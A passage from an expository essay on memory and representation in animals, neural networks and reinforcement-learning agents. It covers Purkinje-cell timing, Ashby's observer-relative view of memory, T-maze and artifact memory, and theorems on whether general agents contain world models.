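Researchers disagree about what this shows. *Flow of Time* describes an older explanation in which the timing comes from granule cells, the numerous small neurons that send signals to Purkinje cells. After a stimulus, the set of active granule cells keeps changing, so the set active at any moment indicates how much time has passed. Learning then only requires adjusting the synapses from the granule cells active at the right moment. This is a good answer to Gallistel's claim that nobody has proposed how a pattern of connections could specify a duration.

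The ferret experiments tested that explanation by stimulating the granule cells' output fibres directly, which bypasses the network that would generate the changing pattern. Gallistel and his co-authors report that the Purkinje cell still learned to pause. It also paused when a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells. However, blocking mGlu7 receptors where the fibres meet the Purkinje cell stopped the fibres from triggering the pause. They conclude that the cell itself measures the interval, stores it and reads it out.

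That would still leave open where in the cell the interval is stored. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model in which chemical changes at each synapse encode the time. If the model is right, the memory is at the synapse after all, but it is not the strength of the connection. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* calls the exact mechanism a matter of debate. The 2026 review *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists both granule-cell timing and learned Purkinje pauses among the cerebellum's mechanisms, so an intact animal might use both.

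The ferret results are one of several challenges to the idea that synaptic strength explains all memory. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* cites them alongside findings from *Aplysia*, the sea snail on which Palmer relied. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* describes experiments in which researchers grew *Aplysia* neurons in culture and used drugs to eliminate the synapses that had formed after learning. The long-term memory persisted in a hidden form and could return. Palmer's "changes in circuitry" may therefore not fully describe what an animal stores, although the finding does not show that the remaining trace is a representation.

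The Purkinje cell is also a simpler case than the ant. It stores a duration, but in these experiments the duration only times a pause. There is no evidence that the cell compares it with another interval or uses it for anything else. Someone who prefers to speak of dispositions can say that the cell has acquired a tendency to pause at a certain time, and that description would leave out little.

### What makes a state a representation

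Both the causal theory and the argument from dead reckoning require more than a lasting effect. To count as a representation, a state should carry information about something, so that the state differs when the thing differs. Something in the system should also be able to use the state for that information, and the state should be capable of being wrong. A dent in a car door carries information about a collision, but nothing in the car uses that information, and the dent cannot misrepresent what hit the door.

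The ant's sum meets all three. It varies with the ant's position, the ant uses it to set a course, and it can be wrong. If someone carries the ant 10 metres east before it starts for home, the sum is still (3, 4), and the ant will run to a point 10 metres east of its nest. Desert ants do make this error on open ground. Q-learning comes closer to the standard than MENACE does, because its update rule uses the entries for the next state as estimates of future reward, which can be too high or too low. A Q-table may therefore represent how good an action is, but not which state it leads to.

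A system can also contain information that it doesn't use. In the task from Langdon and colleagues, the agent should press a lever only if an earlier light was green. Suppose two agents each hold an internal value c, which is +1 after a green light and −1 after a red one, and a value l, which is 0 until the lever appears and then 1. The first agent presses when c + l is greater than 1. With the lever present, the total is 2 after green and 0 after red, so it presses only after green. The second agent has the same two values but presses when 2 × l is greater than 1, so it presses whenever the lever appears, whichever color the light was.

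An observer who measures c can name the colour of the light without error in both agents, although the second agent's behaviour never depends on the colour. Researchers often train a separate program, called a probe, to read information out of a network in this way, and a probe would work equally well on both agents. To tell the agents apart, the observer has to change c. If c flips from +1 to −1 during the delay after a green light, the first agent leaves the lever alone, while the second presses it as before. Researchers make the same kind of intervention on trained networks.

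After such an intervention, the behaviour should change in the way that the altered information would make appropriate. A change of any kind isn't always enough, because damaging almost any part of a system will change what it does. The first agent passes this test, since after the flip it acts as it would have acted after a red light. The system also doesn't have to be using the information at the moment of the test, just as most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials go for months without needing the belief.

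Gallistel makes related complaints about neuroscience. Researchers often claim that the firing of certain neurons encodes a fact because those neurons fire in the relevant situation. He objects that this is only a correlation, and that further experiments often find the same neurons firing for different facts. He also thinks the firing expresses a memory but is not the memory itself, much as the lights in a phone's screen display what the phone has stored elsewhere. This is too strong for short-term memory, which a network may well hold in its activations, but it applies to any memory that outlasts the activity.

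### Memories that share the same weights

Michaelian and Robins's requirement of distinct states seems to exclude ordinary neural networks, where learning one thing changes weights that the network also uses for everything else it has learned. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used this sharing of weights to argue, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, that if human memory works like certain networks, then beliefs and memories as people ordinarily think of them do not exist.

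In everyday psychology, each belief is a separate state that can be active or idle. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Similarly, suppose a butler claims to have slept at a hotel and taken a train, but Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Clouseau might use either belief alone to conclude that the butler is lying.

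Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs", a statement not in its training set, as true. They trained a second network, Network B, on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no particular part of Network B corresponded to the extra statement. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur helped produce a given answer, because every answer depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many answers.

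They considered the reply that each belief is the pattern of activity a statement produces across the network's hidden units. They rejected it because the pattern ends when the input does, whereas a belief about kangaroos lasts for years. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they argued that such dispositions are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is idle.

They conceded that a hidden system of separate encodings might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. A network with two inputs and two weights shows how this is possible. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It should output 3 for the cue (1, 1) and 1 for the cue (1, −1). Weights of 2 and 1 achieve this, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights contribute to both outputs, so neither weight is the memory of either cue. But the pair (2, 1) is the sum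 of (1.5, 1.5), which produces the first output, and (0.5, −0.5), which produces the second. Subtracting the second pair leaves (1.5, 1.5). The network then still outputs 3 for the first cue but outputs 0 for the second, so it has forgotten one thing and nothing else, as Henry did.

We can even tell which memory was active, because when the first cue arrives, the pair (0.5, −0.5) contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The memories separate this way because the two cues do not overlap, meaning that multiplying them term by term and adding the results gives zero. Two weights have room for only two such cues. A third cue, such as (1, 0), can't have its own answer because the existing weights already fix its answer at 2. Ramsey and colleagues could fairly reply that this is no evidence about Network A, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that networks like theirs have such encodings. But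 the example shows that the lack of a separate physical part for each memory does not by itself prove that a network lacks such encodings.

Their argument also targets distinct traces of individual facts, not stored representation in general. They themselves say that Network A stores information about all sixteen statements throughout the network. If that information can't be separated by statement, the network has no distinct trace of each fact, but it may still represent facts about animals, and it would misrepresent them if dogs lost their fur.

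### Remembering without stored content

Overlap is a more serious problem for memories of particular events. Michaelian and Robins describe John Sutton's view that memories blend in a shared network and that people reconstruct them when they recall them. If so, many experiences contribute to one recollection, and it is hard to say which of them caused it. In an example from Sutton and Windhorst, someone sees a green car in a crash at night and remembers it as blue. A trusted friend says that it was green, and the witness later remembers it as green. The new recollection is more accurate, but its colour comes from the friend, so the mistaken one fits the causal theory better.

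Some philosophers have responded by giving up the causal requirement. In Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory, remembering the past means imagining it with the same system that people use to imagine the future. A recollection may therefore have no causal connection to the particular event. The theory does not require a separate trace of each event, but the imagining still draws on stored content from past experience in general.

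Denis Perrin removes the stored content as well. As Michaelian and Robins explain his proposal, seeing a scene is already a process of construction, and constructing it once makes it easier to construct again. The earlier process affects the later one without passing any content to it. They reply that Perrin has described a causal connection but has not yet explained which connections of this kind amount to remembering. Another difficulty is that if a person finds it easier to reconstruct a dinner with fish than one with lamb because the dinner was fish, then the difference in ease carries information about the dinner, and the person's recall depends on it.

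Daniel Hutto and Anco Peeters argue, more radically, that remembering need not involve retrieving stored content at all. They are enactivists, who explain minds by what organisms do in their surroundings and not, at the basic level, by inner representations. On their view, content enters with language and the shared practice of telling stories about the past. Enactivists accept that experience changes the brain, and that the changed state may vary reliably with what happened. They deny that this is enough for content, because content can be true or false, and varying with something else does not by itself make a state true or false.

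The third criterion is meant to meet that objection. The displaced ant is the obvious case to raise against an enactivist, because it runs to the wrong place when its sum no longer matches its position. An enactivist can answer that the ant has failed to get home but that nothing in it is false. Nobody has a settled account of when failure becomes falsehood, and an ant makes no statements that could be false. But both sides must explain the ant's route by something in the ant that changed with each step, kept its value while the ant ate, and set the direction and length of a run the ant had never made.

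## The view that memory depends on how the system is described

An observer who could read the ant's running sum could predict its run home without knowing how it had reached the food, but one who could not would need to know every leg of the outward trip. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that disagreements about memory often arise because one observer can read part of a system's state that another cannot.

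### Two observers of one machine

Ashby describes a calculator that reads a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago an operator magnetised a point on the tape, either positively by closing a switch or negatively by leaving it open. The calculator will now produce a 1 if the point is positive and a 2 if it is negative. An observer who can see the tape can predict the output from the machine's present state without mentioning the past, but one who cannot see it has to ask what the operator did ten minutes ago, and will insist that the machine has a memory.

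Ashby sees no real conflict, because the observers are talking about different systems. One means the calculator, tape and switch, and the other means only the calculator and switch. When hiding part of a determinate system makes the rest unpredictable, an observer may be able to predict the rest again by taking its history into account. Memory is therefore "a relation between a system and an observer". Ashby's other example is a friend's dog that cringes in a corner when a car goes past. The behaviour makes no sense to a visitor until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months earlier. Ashby warns that people who say the dog "has" memory, as it might have a patch of black hair, may be tempted to look for the memory as a thing.

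By this reasoning, Skinner is like the observer who cannot see the tape, because he explained present behaviour by past reinforcement. A physiologist who knew the animal's complete present state would not need its history to predict what it would do next. Skinner denied that people store memories, but his explanations depend on memory in Ashby's sense.

The tape and the switch can stand in for each other only because each switch position corresponds to one magnetisation. MENACE's beads do not correspond one to one with its past games, so opening the boxes reveals the probability of every move but not which games were played. Ashby's argument is about prediction and has little bearing on recollection. Adding the hidden part to the description makes it possible to predict behaviour without the history, but it does not recover the history.

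### States that make the past irrelevant

Researchers in reinforcement learning use a standard version of this idea. A description of a system has the Markov property if the present state and action give as much information about what comes next as the entire history does:

P(next state | present state, action) = P(next state | entire history, action)

Whether the property holds depends on what the description includes. A thrown ball's position and velocity together have it, but its position alone does not, because a single photograph cannot show whether the ball is rising or falling. An observer with only photographs could predict the ball's path by comparing the last two, and by Ashby's rule would credit the ball with memory. Few people would use the word that way, so the need to consult the past is weak evidence that a system remembers in any richer sense.

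A noughts and crosses board has the Markov property. A task is partially observable when the agent's present observation leaves out part of the environment's state that affects what happens next. The agent is then like the observer who cannot see the tape. The lever task from Langdon and colleagues is partially observable, because the colour of a light that has gone out still determines which response earns the reward.

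### One bit in a T-maze

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a junction. At the start, the agent sees a cue for left or right with equal probability. The cue is out of sight at the junction, where the agent earns a reward by turning the way the cue indicated.

Suppose the agent's choice depends only on what it sees at that moment. The junction looks the same after both cues, so the agent turns left with the same probability p in both cases:

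success = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

Training cannot improve on this, because p cancels out. With one stored bit, the agent can succeed every time. It sets the bit to 0 after a left cue and 1 after a right cue, keeps it unchanged along the corridor, and turns accordingly. A network with loops could hold this bit in its activations.

The bit can be stored outside the agent. Suppose the agent with no stored bit has a piece of chalk. After a left cue it starts a line along the left edge of the floor, and after a right cue along the right edge. At every later step it sees which side the line is on and extends it, and at the junction it turns towards that side. The agent succeeds every time, although each choice depends only on its present view. If someone wipes away the line just before the junction in one run out of five, the agent guesses in those runs and is right half the time, so its success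 rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. In a wide corridor the agent would not need chalk. It could walk on the left after a left cue and on the right after a right cue, and its position would carry the information.

In every arrangement that works, the combined state of the agent and the corridor at the junction differs depending on whether the cue was left or right, because the agent cannot reliably take two different actions from identical circumstances. An observer who treats only the agent as the system will say that the agent with the stored bit has memory and the agent with the chalk does not, while an observer who includes the corridor will find one bit in each case.

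### Paths on the floor of a grid

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this kind of external memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In its example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded corner, she knows she must have seen the page unfolded. The chalk line at the junction is likewise an artifact of the cue.

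Their main theorem concerns how much of its history an agent needs. Let H be a history that includes an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees, and let H′ be the same history with that earlier observation removed. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard rule for splitting it up gives

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′) + I(next observation; removed observation | H′)

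The last term is the information the removed observation would add to H′. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines what the removed observation was. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the longer one. In the T-maze, removing the first item from "left cue, corridor, corridor, junction with a line on the left" loses no information.

The proof works only if the artifact determines what the agent observed at one particular earlier step. The chalk line does this in a corridor of known length, but a folded corner might not if it shows only that Alice stopped at some point. The definition is also very broad. If every episode begins with the same view, any different view later counts as an artifact, because it guarantees that the agent saw the first one. The agent can safely forget the first view because it never varies, so the later view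 is hardly serving as external memory.

Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which an agent searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other move, and after each success it went back to the start. Every cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent saw the cells immediately around it, but not the walls or the goal. In some versions, the researchers drew a visible path across the grid.

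The simplest agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels in view. Each action has one weight per pixel, so an agent with fewer weights also sees less. An agent with 16 weights per action sees a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and one with 576 sees the full 24 by 24. About a tenth of the background pixels were black, so with no path, the smallest agent would by chance see no black pixels in roughly thirty of the 169 cells. The table gives the average total reward over thirty runs, which equals the average number of times the agent reached the goal.

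| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Random path | Path left by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,085 |

An agent that had 16 weights per action and could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues say an agent externalises memory when it would need more capacity to do as well without the artifact, which here is the path. They put the externalised amount in this comparison at up to 48 weights per action, the difference between 64 and 16.

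The effect did not appear when the smallest agent had a random path; the agent's total was slightly lower than with no path. The researchers also tested deep Q-networks (DQNs), which replace the weighted sum with a neural network. These passed the test with several kinds of artifact, but never with a misleading path that headed towards the goal and then veered off.

The fading path that the agent left behind it is the closest of these to the chalk line, but it also has the weakest evidence. Conventional DQNs could not learn well in this changing environment, so the researchers used only linear agents, which passed the test at only one size, 256 weights. They beat a 400-weight agent with no path, but that agent had done slightly worse than the 256-weight agent with no path. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Martin (2026) also requires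 an agent to outperform agents of its own size that have no artifact. At 256 weights, the agent with a path led the one without by 757 visits to the goal, only about 1.4 times the standard error of that difference. Martin describes the definition as approximately satisfied in a few cases with this kind of path.

The results for fixed paths are much stronger, but it is less clear that they are about memory. The researchers drew those paths before the agent arrived, so the paths carry information about the grid, not about what the agent did. Geometric landmarks also helped some agents, and the misleading path helped some linear agents. This suggests that visible features helped partly by making places easier to tell apart. A signpost does the same for a driver, but people do not usually call it part of the driver's memory.

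Martin, who uses "memory" to mean capacity, argues that reaching a goal requires a fixed amount of it, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If the agent reaches the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The assumption of a fixed requirement is doubtful, however, because drawing a path changes the problem. An agent that can follow a line needs only a few pixels to choose its next move, so the path may have reduced the capacity that the task requires instead of supplying some of it. This doubt doesn't arise in the T-maze, because the correct turn depends on a cue that is no longer present, and something has to carry one bit from the cue to the junction.

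Slime moulds are a natural example of organisms that make trails and then use them. Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein argue that these trails are a form of external memory, and Martin and colleagues make a similar case for their paths. Slime moulds also retain information inside their bodies. *Physarum polycephalum* grows as a network of tubes, and *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on its cognition, describes how the tubes thicken near food and shrink farther away. The altered network encodes where the food was and can affect how the organism responds when it finds more food in the same direction. Someone who draws the system's boundary at the edge of the organism will count the tubes as its memory and the trail as part of its surroundings, although both are lasting physical changes that affect where it goes next.

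### Classifying memory by the task

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, propose definitions that researchers can apply by counting. An agent's context length, K, is the largest number of steps that it can process at once, where each step consists of an observation, an action and a reward. The correlation horizon, ξ, measures the delay between an event and a decision that depends on it:

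ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

Here t_e is the time when the event begins, Δt is how long it lasts, and t_r is the time of the decision. Suppose a T-maze shows its cue only at step 0, which counts as Δt = 0, and the agent reaches the junction at step 9. Then ξ = 9 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 10. An agent with K = 10 still has the cue in its context at the junction, so the task tests its short-term memory. For an agent with K = 5, the cue has dropped out of the context by then, so the same maze tests long-term memory. If every horizon in a task is 1, no decision depends on an earlier step and the task has the Markov property.

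Under these definitions, no fixed number of steps separates short-term from long-term memory. An agent may need only short-term memory in one corridor but long-term memory in a longer one. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that nobody can define an agent's memory in isolation. Ashby's view is similar, but he relates memory to an observer rather than to a task.

The definitions help researchers avoid mistaking short-term memory for long-term memory. In one test, an agent saw an object in a small room, walked down a corridor and had to turn towards a matching object at the end. The agent used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a context length of 14. It did well when the corridor's length varied between runs, giving horizons from 7 to 22, but failed when the horizon was always 22. A researcher who tried only the variable version could have credited the agent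 with long-term memory, although the object may still have been within its context in many of the successful runs.

Psychologists usually use "declarative" for memory of facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and "procedural" for memory of skills such as riding a bicycle. Cherepanov and colleagues also define these terms, but by multiplying the number of environments by the number of episodes in each. They call the memory declarative if the product is 1 and procedural if it is greater than 1. The count has to apply to the information in question, not to the agent's training as a whole. Memory of the cue in a single run of the T-maze is declarative, because 1 × 1 = 1. If the agent learned over a thousand runs to turn the way the cue indicates, its memory of that rule is procedural, because 1 × 1,000 = 1,000.

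These definitions describe what a task requires but not how an agent does it. Suppose an agent with K = 1 succeeds in a T-maze with a horizon of 10. It may hold the cue in a recurrent network, look it up in an external store or draw a chalk line, and in each case it has long-term memory by these definitions. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary. They cite an experiment by Ben Deverett and colleagues in which an agent with no special memory component learned to track time intervals through patterns in its own actions.

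Counting episodes also leaves out a difference that matters to the philosophical debate. An agent might keep every episode on cards, like the imaginary deck in Watkins and Dayan's proof, and look up a single game from last week. Because that information crosses from one episode to another, it counts as procedural, as do MENACE's beads, even though the beads preserve only a running total and not the individual games. Someone who thinks reinforcement leaves only dispositions and someone who thinks it leaves stored records could therefore agree on every classification and still disagree about what is inside the agent.

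### What an intervention can settle

Ashby's book also describes a test for whether one variable has an immediate effect on another. An experimenter holds everything else constant, changes the first variable and sees whether the second behaves differently. Ashby compares this to trying the switches in a strange room to find out which one works the light.

Suppose the cue in the T-maze indicated left. Just before the junction, an experimenter moves the chalk line to the right edge of the floor without changing the agent. An agent that relies on the line now turns right, while one that relies on its internal bit still turns left. If the experimenter instead flips the bit and doesn't move the line, the first agent turns left and the second turns right. These results don't depend on whether the experimenter counts the line as part of the agent. The line also meets the earlier criteria for a representation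 about as well as the bit does, since it varies with the cue, the agent uses it to choose a direction, and it can be wrong.

Ashby's two observers also make different predictions after an intervention. If someone re-magnetises the tape after the operator has left, the observer who can see the tape still predicts the output correctly, but the observer who relies on the switch gets it wrong. Their descriptions are equally good only while nobody interferes with the tape. The tape carries the effect of the switch under either description, although Ashby is right that an observer who includes more of the system may no longer need to refer to the past. Ashby called memory in the brain "only partly objective", which allows for an objective part.

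Martin and colleagues trained separate agents with and without paths, which is a less direct test than moving the chalk line. Their results show that a path can make the task easier to learn. Erasing or moving the path in front of a trained agent would test whether the agent relied on it at that moment.

Experimenters also need to choose when to intervene. Ashby points out that a variable may have an effect in some states and not in others. If the next value of y is 2uy − z, and z is 0, then changing u from 0 to 1 makes no difference when y is 0, but raises the next value of y from 0 to 2 when y is 1. Likewise, flipping the agent's bit halfway along the corridor will not change its next step, because it walks forward after either cue. Some agents might follow a chalk line whenever they see one and use the bit only when there is no line. If there were a line at the junction, flipping the bit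 would have no effect there unless the experimenter first erased the line.

What an observer finds also depends on the size of the parts examined. Ashby asks whether the brewing industry in England is localised. An exciseman can point to each brewery in his district, but a map-maker cannot mark any one county as the centre of brewing, and each is correct at his own scale. Similarly, a network might spread the cue across a thousand units, so that changing any one unit would not affect the turn but changing the whole pattern would reverse it. An experimenter who tested the units only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network had not kept the cue.

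## Whether training on reward alone builds an internal model

None of the learning rules described so far requires an agent to model its environment. An agent trained by such a rule might still develop a model if it could not do well without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a model of their environment.

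They define a world model as an approximate transition function, which gives the probability, within some margin of error, that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, says that people also call video generators and learned simulators world models, and that some would view any action policy as implicitly containing one. By that last definition even MENACE has a world model, so the narrower definition is more useful here.

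### Reading probabilities from choices

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. It sees the whole state, receives a goal, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

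The agent doesn't have to be perfect. A failure rate of δ means that its chance of success at every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.25, for example, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time at a goal that the best possible policy achieves 80 per cent of the time. None of these assumptions involves reward, so the theorem applies to any agent this capable, however it came about. It doesn't show whether training on reward will produce one.

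Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticking door that opens on 70 per cent of attempts. An experimenter who does not know this figure asks the robot to press a red or blue button and then try the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

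When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so the robot should press blue. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so it should press red. The experimenter raises k one step at a time, sees the robot switch at 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10. But the robot would switch at 7 for any probability from about 0.65 to 0.74. More attempts would narrow this range, and a less reliable robot would widen it. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can pick an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

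Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate made in this way satisfies

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. Each attempt at the door adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.5 at depth 3, which is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never further off than that. At depth 101, or fifty attempts, it is about 0.07. Even a poor agent reveals a good deal if its goals are deep enough. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible has a bound of about 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.07 at depth 1,001. Rare events are harder to recover. For an outcome with probability 0.01, a perfect agent's bound at depth 101 is 0.014, so the extracted model could leave the outcome out altogether.

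Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. However, these model-based agents had learned an explicit transition model and planned with it, although the extraction procedure had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore supports the procedure but is no evidence that reward creates a model in an agent built without one.

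### Short horizons, random choices and hidden states

A second theorem shows that the agent's goals must extend beyond the next step. Suppose an agent only has to achieve a result with its next action, and always picks the best action. If it pushes a door instead of pulling it, pushing may work 90 per cent of the time and pulling 40, or pushing 2 per cent and pulling 1. The choice shows that pushing is at least as likely to work, but puts no limit on either probability. Richens and colleagues prove the general result with an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no procedure could work them out from the agent's choices.

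Cross's learner receives a payoff after each action, so even good performance is no reason to expect it to have a world model. MENACE's results depend on what happens several moves later, but it has only one goal, so an experimenter cannot test it with the either-or queries. The same is true of a finished Q-table for a single task. The theorem would apply to an agent with a separate table for each of thousands of goals, even if none of the tables included a transition probability, because an experimenter could compare what the agent does under different goals.

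*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions, including the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons achieves the either-or goal exactly half the time, whatever the door does. This is always at least half the best possible success rate, so the agent satisfies a failure rate of 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. For failure rates below 0.5, Cifuentes proves that an experimenter can still recover the probabilities by watching which button the agent favours, although the guarantee is weaker. With fifty attempts, a door that opens half the time and an optimal agent, the error bound is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

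Cifuentes also shows that simpler queries can work very well. Suppose a different door opens 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between one attempt in which the door must open and s attempts in which it must stay shut every time. The first has a 0.3 chance of success, and the second has a chance of 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 for three attempts and 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 for four. An optimal agent that never chooses at random picks the second when s is 3 and the first when s is 4. From these two choices, the experimenter can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

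The other assumption was that the agent can see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that the result for random choices holds without it, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that cannot tell where it is can wander at random, and it will eventually reach the door and try it as often as necessary. No other strategy does better, so the agent needs knowledge only to choose the first button.

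As Cifuentes points out, the agent in this case can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes rather than the true state, it would not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. An agent could hardly learn how often a door opens if it never got any sign that it had opened. Reward could provide that sign if the training process could see the door, but an agent trained only on results it can observe itself might never meet the theorem's conditions.

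### Information in a policy and a model that the agent uses

Suppose two robots give the right answer to every query about the first door. One stores the number 0.7 and calculates which alternative is likelier. The other stores a list of answers, blue for values of k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. An experimenter extracts the same estimate from both, but editing what they store has different effects. If someone changes the first robot's number to 0.3, it will switch from blue to red at 3 instead of 7. It will also change its behaviour in any other task that uses the number, perhaps by taking a longer route to avoid the door. Changing one answer in the second robot's list changes only that answer.

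Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They write that it does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it does not support deeper claims about what the agent knows. They call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, since anyone who has the policy can compute the model from it.

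An agent that handled every goal could not work from a list like the one in the example. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the list would soon be impossibly long. A network of reasonable size would have to exploit what the correct answers have in common, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. A truly general agent is therefore likely to store a model. But the extraction uses only a small fraction of the goals. In the 20-state environment there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With fifty queries for each, a list would need 100,000 answers, which any computer could store.

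The theorem answers one form of the view that memory depends on the description. An observer can attribute a model to almost anything. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem, which they summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only, under strong assumptions, that a good regulator does not choose at random. By that standard, a machine that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. Decision theorists can similarly assign beliefs and preferences to a policy that picks its actions at random. In the example of the sticking door, though, the figure of 0.7 has to come from the robot, because the experimenter has never tried the door and supplies only the questions and the arithmetic.

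By the earlier criteria for a representation, a general agent has a state that carries information about how its environment works. That information can also be wrong, for instance if someone repairs the door. The agent's choices alone don't show whether the rest of the agent uses the information as a representation of the door, because that depends on its internal workings.

### What an agent must remember about a hidden difference

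Much of what a policy encodes is in its weights, which change slowly. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider what an agent has to keep in memory during an episode when it isn't told which of several environments it is in. Their test environment, ForkWorld, resembles the T-maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent can see whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying them.

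At the fork, the correct action with normal controls is the wrong one with swapped controls. If the agent's memory were the same in both cases, its action would be too. Yamin and colleagues turn this argument into an inequality. They measure how far two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0, where they are identical, to 1, where they never overlap. For the contents of memory at the fork under the two sets of controls,

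difference ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂

where each η is the agent's shortfall from the best possible value, divided by the product of the chance of reaching the fork, the discount applied by then and the cost of a wrong action. Suppose the agent always reaches the fork, the discount is 0.95, a wrong action costs 0.8 and the shortfall is 0.076. Each η is 0.076 / (0.95 × 0.8) = 0.1, so the difference is at least 0.8. Someone who saw only the agent's memory could then tell which controls were in force about 90 per cent of the time, if each was equally common.

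Telling the two cases apart takes only one bit, and that bit doesn't describe how either set of controls works. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can decode the dynamics from memory if the memory is also good enough to predict the value of a family of extra goals, each of which tests something about the next state, such as whether the agent will be one cell higher. If two memories agree on all these values for every action, they must also nearly agree on where each action leads. A decoder can therefore use the memory and a proposed action to predict the next state. The result depends mostly on the extra condition, since a memory that predicts the outcomes of enough one-step tests already contains the one-step dynamics in another form.

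Yamin and colleagues trained several kinds of deep Q-network in ForkWorld, eight times each. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and lost 0.01 for every step. After training, they fitted one program to identify the controls from the agent's internal state at the fork, and another to predict the next cell from that state and the agent's action. The last column gives the error of always predicting the most common next cell.

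| Agent | Success rate | Controls identified after the first visit to the fork | Error in predicting the next cell | Error without using the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own past actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

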